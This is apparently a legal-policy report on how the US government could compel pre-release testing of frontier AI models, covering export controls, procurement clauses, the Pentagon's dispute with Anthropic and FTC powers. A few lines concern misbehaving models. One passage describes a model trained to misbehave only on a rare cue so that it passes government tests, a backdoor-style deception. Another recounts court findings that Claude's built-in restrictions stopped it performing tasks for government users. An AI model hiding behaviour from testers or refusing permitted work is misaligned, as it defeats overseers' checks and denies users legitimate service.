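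Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and 90 minutes to act, so it blocked access for everyone rather than sort customers by nationality and risk prosecution for each mistake. The June 26 letter avoided this problem by approving whole organizations, including their foreign staff, so nobody had to check individual passports.

### Weights, outputs and use

Whether Commerce had the authority depends largely on what it was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities: the model's weights, the dangerous material it can produce, and any use of the running model.

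Export law fits a model's weights best. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so sending them abroad is exporting technology in a fairly ordinary sense. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of advanced models under export control, as Pillsbury describes, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Customers could have kept using Fable 5 under a control on weights, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses the chatbot. The control would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein points out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

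Controlling outputs is legally possible but harder. If Fable 5 writes a working attack for a user in another country, that text could count as "technology" if it is information needed to develop or use an EAR-controlled item. The user receives the text, so a release has clearly taken place. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, without identifying any outputs or the controlled items they might help build. Outputs that don't exist yet are also a problem for Commerce, because BIS has taken the position that potential access alone to technology is not a release.

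An output control would also be easier to obey, because a company could block the dangerous answers and leave the rest of the service running. To justify a complete shutdown on this theory, the government would have to show that the filters were too weak to rely on, which is the factual question it and Anthropic disagreed about.

The broadest reading of the letter, that any foreign use of the model is an export, has the least support in law. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as a service. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a company exports software when it lets people abroad download it, but not when it lets them use it on an American server, as long as they receive no code, license key or controlled technology. Fable 5 customers send prompts and get answers,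 but never receive the model.

The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from object code, the version a computer runs, but the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answer a deemed export.

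The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation can be cheaper than reverse engineering and a distilled model may be good enough to matter for national security. That is a stronger reason for Congress to change the law than for a court to read the existing text as if it had already changed.

Anthropic might have had another defense, because the EAR exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated. But that defense would be hard to reconcile with its best argument, that users never receive the software.

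Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, said the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. He also wrote that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would remove much of the doubt by adding remote access to the activities that Commerce can control under the 2018 Act. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's existence also weakens the government's position on the June letter. Mayer Brown reads the bill as legislators' judgment that Commerce needs more authority to regulate remote access.

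The House and Senate versions of the bill differ greatly in scope. The table compares the House text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, with the Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items covered | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under the 2018 Act | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Kind of access | Any network connection, including the internet | Rented computing infrastructure |
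| Users covered | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to specified countries, including China |
| Required finding | Use of the item could pose a serious risk | Use of the item has demonstrated a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The House version could support another letter like the one to Anthropic. A model on an American server would still have to be an "item" under the 2018 Act, but Commerce would no longer have to argue that answering a prompt counts as transferring technology.

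The Senate version would not support such a letter. It deals with foreign adversaries who rent computing power, for example to train a model that can help build weapons. A chatbot is finished software, which the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure excludes. A worldwide ban would also go far beyond the listed countries. The bill was still pending on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

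BIS has regulated some remote access to advanced chips by controlling their export. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Because the regulated export is a shipment of chips, the rule avoids the question the Anthropic letter raised. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

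### Trading release for testing

Export controls don't give the government the power to test a model, but it can make testing a condition of a license the company wants. A company that applies for a license has to describe the item, the recipients and the intended use, and BIS can ask for more information and attach conditions. These conditions can be detailed. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, limits sales to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers, and requires the buyer to screen its own customers so that unauthorized parties can't use the chips remotely.

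A license for a model could similarly require the developer to give CAISI a month's access to a version without safeguards, or to submit each major update for testing. The developer would agree because it would otherwise lose its foreign customers. If it later broke the conditions, it would violate export law, which carries much heavier consequences than leaving a voluntary agreement.

Anthropic and Commerce negotiated a similar bargain in June. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered technical staff to work with government evaluators, computing power for their testing, rapid notice of serious bypasses, and threat reports before publication. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the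 company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

The government probably gained less from the letter than this list suggests. Anthropic had been giving US agencies early access for nearly two years, and those agencies had tested Fable 5 before its launch. The scale of the help and the threat behind it are new. The exact terms of the three commitments in Lutnick's letter are undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach.

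The reluctant company with the unannounced hacking model is a harder case because BIS can't name a model it doesn't know about, and export law doesn't require a company to announce that it has trained one. Once the model was public, Commerce could act as it did against Anthropic, but it would be too late to test the model before release.

If officials did hear of the model before release, their strongest legal basis for acting would be foreign employees' access to it. A letter limited to the weights would fit the deemed-export rule well. Foreign researchers with access to the weights would have to stop working on the model until BIS issued a license, and BIS could make testing a condition of the license. This might work quickly against a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but it would have little effect on a company whose technical staff are all citizens or permanent residents.

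A more basic limit is that export controls don't cover domestic use. An American in Ohio who uses a model on a server in Virginia exports nothing. Commerce cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. A developer that verified its users' nationality could lawfully keep serving Americans in a future dispute. It would lose a lot of revenue, but a dangerous model would still be available to anyone with proof of American nationality, including criminals. Export controls are also a poor tool against models whose weights are already public.

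### Standards, review and the courts

Commerce published no standard that other developers could use to judge when to expect a letter. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether his department had evaluated competing models the same way, and what it would take to lift the restriction (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead place models above stated technical thresholds in an existing holding category on its control list, so that every developer would know which models were covered.

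The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's procedure for emerging technologies, which provides for an interagency process and public notice, before treating the models as such a technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave a partial answer in July. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary license applications, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter.

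Speed is the best argument for this exemption. If a company is about to ship dangerous equipment, a review by four departments might not finish before the equipment leaves. The argument is weaker for a decision that cut off hundreds of millions of users and lasted more than two weeks, because other agencies could have reviewed it in that time.

Kessler also testified that the letter was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He didn't describe what CAISI had concluded before June 12. The only public account of its opinion comes from Anthropic and is favorable.

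Courts offer limited protection because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary provisions for judicial review of agency action. A challenger generally has to argue that the agency acted outside its statutory power or violated the Constitution. Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did on June 23. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. It argued that the directive exceeded the 2018 Act, among other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

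Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that there was nothing left for a judge to stop. Short, informal restrictions are generally hard to challenge in court. A company that has lost its main product wants it back within days, and a settlement is usually faster than a ruling. The government can then use the same legal theory in another letter without a court having ruled on it.

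The dispute also raised suspicions of retaliation. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. In August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's measures, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. That ruling doesn't show that Commerce acted from the same motive, and officials did have Amazon's finding. But Commerce had published no criteria, so it had little to cite when critics asked why it had singled out one company.

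### The effect on cooperation

Anthropic cooperated more after the letter than before it, at least in its stated commitments. OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request while Fable 5 was still offline, but called the government's reviews unsustainable, as Axios reported. These are the clearest public signs of the letter's effect on developers, but they don't show how much the companies would have offered without it.

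Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June executive order. Lawyers at the firm Spencer Fane conclude that such directives make the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

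Developers may also reasonably conclude from the episode that a good test result won't protect them. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, and it still lost the product three days after launch. If a report of a narrow flaw can lead to a worldwide shutdown, outside researchers may hesitate to report one, and companies might prefer that fewer people look for flaws or that they report only to the company. Anthropic instead opened a program for researchers to submit possible bypasses of Fable 5.

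Customers may also put pressure on developers. Spencer Fane advises businesses to ask AI vendors for a contractual assurance that their models face no pending or threatened export-control action, and for prompt notice if that changes. A developer that must give this assurance has a commercial reason to resolve the government's concerns before launching a model, even if it thinks it would win in court.

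## Conditions on federal contracts, grants and land

The federal government also buys AI, and it can make testing a condition of the sale. This needs no new regulatory power, because a customer may decline any product it hasn't examined. Procurement is therefore a sound legal basis for testing the models that agencies use, but a much weaker one for models they don't buy, such as the reluctant company's unannounced hacking model.

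### Ways to buy tested models

The simplest method is a contract clause that requires the developer to submit a model for testing before an agency uses it. An agency can also give tested models extra credit when it compares bids, so each company can decide whether the sale is worth the testing.

A more ambitious method would copy FedRAMP, the program through which the government approves cloud services. An assessor examines a service's security once, and other agencies can then rely on the result. Anthropic's Claude received an authorization at FedRAMP's highest level in June 2025. But FedRAMP assessors check matters such as encryption and access controls, not whether the model inside the service can write an exploit, so a program for models would need its own tests.

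Approval would also have to be quick. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had version 5.1 by September. If approval took even six months, agencies would mostly approve models that developers had already replaced.

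Buyers can make a voluntary test hard to avoid. In CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access*, Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security says voluntary frameworks "gain teeth" when procurement officials, insurers and customers start expecting them.

### What the current rules demand

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued two AI memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. It requires them to complete pre-deployment testing and an impact assessment for "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't inspect the model may test it by sending queries and observing the answers. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

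"Pre-deployment" here means before the agency starts using the system, which may be long after the public began using it. The tests also concern the agency's intended use of the system. For example, a benefits office that buys a chatbot to help decide claims must check whether the chatbot wrongly recommends denying them. The memorandum does not require the office to check whether the same model could break into the office's network.

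Under M-25-22, which covers purchasing, agencies are to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate a system's performance and that stop vendors from training on nonpublic government data without consent. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires vendors of large language models to supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar description, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias evaluations. None of the three memoranda requires a developer to submit an unreleased model or to test for dangerous abilities.

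The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, went further in a March 2026 draft clause. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let the government test an AI system at any time with its own benchmarks and require the company to provide an interface for running them automatically. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chose, so they could include hacking.

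However, the right applied to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so testers would have examined a finished product with its safeguards on. The draft barred the system from refusing requests because of the company's "discretionary policies", but it did not require the company to retrain the model, so any refusals that came from training would have remained.

The draft also asked companies to make reasonable efforts to give the government a successor model 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. If a company planned to switch agencies to a new model on November 1, officials would get it by October 2, though the public might have had it since August. Agencies and companies could negotiate different successor terms in individual orders, but they could not change the government's right to run benchmarks.

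The government could request existing commercial documents, such as system cards and descriptions of known limitations and bias-testing methods. The company would have to report security incidents within 72 hours, and any change that materially weakened the model's safeguards within seven days of identifying it. Reports of weakened safeguards could help testers by showing when an earlier result was out of date.

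GSA first postponed the draft and extended the comment period to April 3 (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). On June 17 it proposed a revision that covers large language models processing government data (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). The revision drops a license to use a contractor's system for any lawful government purpose and lets companies withhold trade secrets from the documentation they provide (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). This exception matters for safety testing because a developer may well regard its detailed results on dangerous abilities as a trade secret. The clause was still a proposal as of July 20 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

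### The national security memorandum of June 2026

Military and intelligence agencies follow separate rules. Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, three days after Executive Order 14409. It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the AI these agencies adopt but does not specify what the tests should cover. The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until October 3 to submit standard methods.

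The memorandum also provides for joint red-teaming by the government and AI developers, but only those that are "willing", and mainly to protect American models against theft and copying. It replaced a 2024 memorandum from President Biden that told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release.

The memorandum's requirements on control are much stricter. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore keep testing a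 company's model after it stops using it, which is sensible because ending the contract doesn't make the model less dangerous.

Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn these policies into contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Those terms could require rigorous tests, but the memorandum also directs agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", so an official who wants a month to test a new model has to justify the delay.

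### How much the government's business is worth

The leading developers earn little of their revenue from direct federal contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026, so the agreement's maximum, averaged to $100 million a year, would have been about 0.7 percent of it. OpenAI's revenue was running above $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so even $200 million in a single year would have been less than 1 percent. Both companies also offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for $1 for the first year.

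Indirect business is worth much more, because government contractors build these models into their products and use them in their work. Anthropic told the California court that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

The company that made that estimate needed to show serious harm, and it assumed that contractors would have to drop Anthropic even in their commercial work, which no statute requires. The government's lawful leverage is somewhere between the two figures. It is probably enough to make a developer accept a month of testing, but not give up a major product.

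The government also needs the developers. If it refuses to buy a frontier model, its own staff have to work with a weaker one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-known use of procurement power against an AI developer concerned limits on government use of a model, not testing for dangerous abilities. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under a policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and its chief executive, Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

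In February 2026, Hegseth threatened both to invoke the Defense Production Act and to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defense work. The threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Claude is essential to national security and the second implies that it is a danger to it.

Anthropic kept the two restrictions. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal supply chain risk designation, the first applied to an American company, followed on March 3, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon relied on two statutes that give the risk similar names but define it differently, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation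 under each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage, extract data from or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
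| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. It also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage and doesn't cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. The official was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and told Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

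Government testing played an important part in the ruling. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, without Anthropic's supervision. The Pentagon never explained why these tests would miss a sabotaged model. A model trained to misbehave only in response to a rare cue could pass them, but the Pentagon offered the court no evidence of this.

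Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement about Claude's use in a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. In his view, the exclusion did not violate the First Amendment because the Pentagon acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not on the company's support for AI regulation.

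The two definitions explain part of the difference. A supplier that trains a model to refuse certain orders is hard to call an adversary, but it could be a "person" who manipulates how a product works. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, although the California case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The courts also interpreted some of the facts differently. The California judge noted that when Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly on a fix.

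Judge Karen Henderson, the dissenter in Washington, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

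For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it can't make contractors stop using Claude for other customers. The government conceded in California that no statute supported Hegseth's broader ban.

But the ban did damage before a judge blocked it on March 26. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A contractor can't wait several months to learn whether an order from the defense secretary is lawful, so an informal threat is powerful, whether the government wants a company to drop a restriction or submit a model for testing.

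The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law could let officials exclude a developer that refuses testing. They could argue that an untested model might not perform as intended, and that the refusal itself justifies exclusion. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. In its rehearing request, Anthropic similarly argues that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

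Excluding a developer would still not give testers access to its model. It might also make developers less candid, because the D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's own account of the restrictions it builds into Claude. The government designated Anthropic over restrictions the company wouldn't remove, and within four months used an export-control letter against it over safeguards the government considered too weak. The two actions came from different departments and concerned different uses, but a developer looking at both would have trouble telling how restrictive a model should be.

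The dispute also showed how reluctant the government is to go without a leading model. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and allowed up to six months to phase it out. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, the NSA reportedly began using Mythos. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that a government unhappy with a model could simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). That is a buyer's ordinary remedy, and even the California ruling left the Pentagon free to use it, but the Pentagon seemed less willing to accept it than any other.

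### A clause for models the government doesn't buy

Ordinary procurement terms don't reach a model that a company has built but isn't selling to the government. A clause that did would have to contain something like this:

1. The clause covers every general-purpose model that the company or its affiliates develop with hacking ability above a stated level, whether or not the government buys it.
2. The company tells CAISI when it finishes training such a model, and at least 60 days before releasing it.
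3. For 30 days before release, CAISI may test the model on the company's servers, including a version without safeguards.
4. The company does not release the model until the 30 days are over.
5. CAISI keeps trade secrets confidential and uses the results only to assess risks and warn those who need to prepare.
6. If the company breaks these terms, the government may end the contract and refuse new ones.
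7. A company that resells another developer's model must get that developer to accept the same terms.

The last term is necessary because agencies often buy models through cloud providers and other contractors. GSA addressed this in its March draft by making the contractor responsible for the developer's compliance. The fourth term delays release without giving the government a veto, which would turn the contract into a license.

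A president who ordered agencies to use this clause would probably rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president set policies for an economical and efficient procurement system. Since 1979 courts have looked for a close enough connection between the policy and those goals. President Biden relied on the Act in 2021 when he required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The federal appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against him. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act lets the president make the government's purchasing more efficient, but not regulate contractors' employees to make the contractors more efficient. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate, but later vacated its decision because Biden had ended the requirement.

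Testing a model that an agency is about to use easily meets this standard, since a bad purchase wastes money. For other models, the government's best argument is that commercial models often become government products the next year. That argument works only when the company plans to sell the model to agencies. The government could also argue that criminals might use any powerful model to attack federal networks, at great public expense. A court that rejected the vaccine mandate would almost certainly reject this argument, because the same reasoning would let the government regulate a truck manufacturer's civilian trucks on the grounds that someone might drive one into a federal building.

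An agency acting without a presidential order would have a similar problem, because federal competition law allows restrictive contract terms only as far as the agency's needs require or another law authorizes. A company that objected could file a protest before bidding closed, and the agency would have to explain why it needed to test a model it wasn't buying.

The clause would also have to satisfy the rule against unconstitutional conditions, which stops the government from using a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it regulated what the groups said outside the funded program. The government may decide what its own money buys, but it has much less freedom to control the recipient's other activities.

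A developer would first have to identify a right that the testing clause infringes. The 30-day delay is the term most open to challenge because releasing software can be a form of speech, though courts have not settled how far speech protection extends to AI models. The duty to let CAISI test the model is easier to defend if the government protects trade secrets and the company knows the terms before it signs. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term as a business dispute instead of protected speech, which would help the government, but that term concerned a product the Pentagon was using.

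A narrower clause would have a much better chance in court. It would cover any product built on the same underlying model as one the government uses, whatever its name or safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so a contract for one could reasonably have required tests of both. Developers tend to sell one main model to all their customers, so such a clause would reach many frontier models. Requiring the test before public release would still be the hardest part to justify, unless the government planned to use the model from the day of its release.

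Even the broad clause would bind only companies that sign it. The reluctant company could decline federal work and release its hacking model without telling anyone in advance. It would lose little direct revenue, though it might worry about customers who are federal contractors. Congress could strengthen the clause by authorizing it in a statute, which would settle whether the president has the power to impose it but not whether it is constitutional. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine that whether Congress will link pre-release review to eligibility for federal contracts remains unresolved.

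### Grants and federal sites

Grants offer less leverage over frontier developers because the largest developers get their money from investors and customers. Grant conditions could instead influence those customers by requiring a university or state health department that spends federal money on AI to choose a model that CAISI has tested. Congress would have to authorize the condition, state it clearly and connect it to the purpose of the grant. The current administration has mainly used AI-related grant conditions to discourage state regulation. A December 2025 order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considers onerous.

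Land may be more useful because a large data center needs a big site, a lot of electricity and many permits. President Biden tried to use these needs in Executive Order 14141, which he signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for AI data centers. In return, companies would have to evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there, pay the full cost of construction and meet security standards.

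The requirement was tied to the site rather than to government purchases, so it could have covered a model that no agency intended to buy. It also fit the legal limits better than a contract clause about unrelated models, since the government would have been setting terms for work on its own property. But a developer could avoid it by training elsewhere. A company could also train a model in a private data center and use the federal site only to serve customers, so a lease would need to define which models it covered.

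Trump left the order in place when he rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but revoked it on July 23 of that year. His replacement, Executive Order 14318, still supports building data centers on federal land and speeds up permits, but drops the requirement to evaluate models. The Energy Department has since offered sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A future president could restore the requirement for new leases with another order. Adding it to an existing lease would generally require the company's consent, and data center leases can run for decades.

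## Powers that other federal agencies already hold

Federal agencies hold many powers over private business, and some of these powers could apply to a developer that refuses to submit a model for testing. A developer can avoid purchasing conditions by not selling to the government, but it can't avoid regulation that way.

### The Institute for Law & AI's survey

The broadest study of these powers is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in July 2024. It examines which existing statutes could help the government track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models, and deliberately includes unlikely candidates. It sorts the statutes into eleven groups, starting with the most useful, and estimates in words how likely the government was to use each one. It doesn't predict who would win a lawsuit, because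 that would depend on the details. The institute's short answer was that existing law could not support a complete oversight system.

The table gives the first seven groups in the institute's order.

| Authority | Forecast in 2024 | Events since |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reasonably likely to see further use | Reporting order revoked in 2025, Title I threat in 2026 |
| Export controls | New uses likely soon | June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
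| Emergency powers | Economic powers already in use, communications powers unlikely | Order behind the AI reporting proposal revoked, tariff ruling in 2026 |
| Conditions on federal funding | Reasonably likely | Draft contract clauses |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for tracking | Orders to chatbot companies in 2025, subpoenas in 2026 |
| Review of foreign investment | Unlikely to be used directly | No known use to obtain a model for testing |
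| Atomic Energy Act | Somewhat unlikely to support licensing | Voluntary nuclear-risk testing |

The ranking has proved fairly accurate, but the government has used these powers differently from how LawAI expected. LawAI thought the government was unlikely to use Title I aggressively because recent administrations had been so hesitant about it. It expected the First Amendment to be the main legal obstacle to export controls on models, but in June 2026 the harder question was whether a foreigner who uses a chatbot has received an export. It saw little sign that the FTC wanted a broad role in AI safety, but two years later the FTC was investigating the leading developers.

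The laws against biological and chemical weapons are near the bottom of the list. They let the government ask a court to stop someone from knowingly helping others to develop such weapons. LawAI found no case in which the government had used them against a general technology that a third party might misuse, and doubted that courts would find the developer's help "knowing". But if CAISI tested a model, told the company that it gave real help with a nerve agent, and the company released it anyway, the company would struggle to argue that it didn't know. Its lawyers might therefore advise it to decline the test.

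### Special reports to the FTC

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file written reports even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to study how chatbots that act as companions affect children and teenagers (FTC, 2025).

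The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer under oath. The companies had to describe how they had tested and red-teamed their products, what standards a product had to meet before deployment, and who approved it. They also had to list the safety measures they had considered but not adopted, and explain why. An outside tester with a month's access to the model would probably never learn about those measures.

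The order covered products that a company "is developing or plans to deploy". If the FTC sent the reluctant company a similar order about models with strong hacking ability, the company would have to disclose its unannounced model and the results of its own tests. Very few other federal powers could uncover a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

But the company plans to release the model within weeks, so a report due in 45 days might arrive too late. The FTC could set a shorter deadline, though a judge might find it unreasonable. The FTC could also require regular reports, because section 6(b) allows annual reports as well as special ones. An order to ten or more companies would normally need clearance from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act, but there are fewer than ten frontier developers.

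Turning the answers into findings takes longer. In January 2024, the FTC ordered AI developers and cloud providers to report on their partnerships, and it published its staff's report a year later (FTC, 2025).

The automatic penalty for ignoring an order is small, although lying in the report is a crime. The statute sets the penalty at $100 a day, since raised to several hundred dollars for inflation, starting 30 days after the FTC notifies the company that it is late. At $700 a day, ignoring the order for a year would cost about $255,000. The FTC can also ask a court to order the company to comply, and a company that disobeys the court risks much larger fines for contempt.

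The FTC would probably overcome a developer's best objection, which is that the agency was using a consumer protection law to collect national security information. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a case about FTC reports, the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. The inquiry would probably be within the FTC's authority because hacking harms consumers and how a company tests its products is part of its business practices.

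Sharing the report would be harder. The FTC promises to publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The law lets it share such material with law enforcement agencies, but CAISI isn't one, so the FTC would probably have to bring in CAISI's experts as its own consultants. Otherwise its consumer protection lawyers would have to judge whether a hacking result was alarming.

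### Safety claims and the FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC can also sue a company for deceptive claims, which are claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. If a developer advertises that its model can't help criminals break into computers, the FTC can demand the tests behind that claim.

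This gives developers a reason to test their models but also to say less about them, because a reluctant company that says nothing about its model has deceived nobody.

The ban on unfair practices applies regardless of what a company says. It covers any practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC can ask a federal judge to stop a company that is "about to violate" the law, so in principle it could try to block the release of a dangerous model, including to Americans. A judge can issue a temporary order within days.

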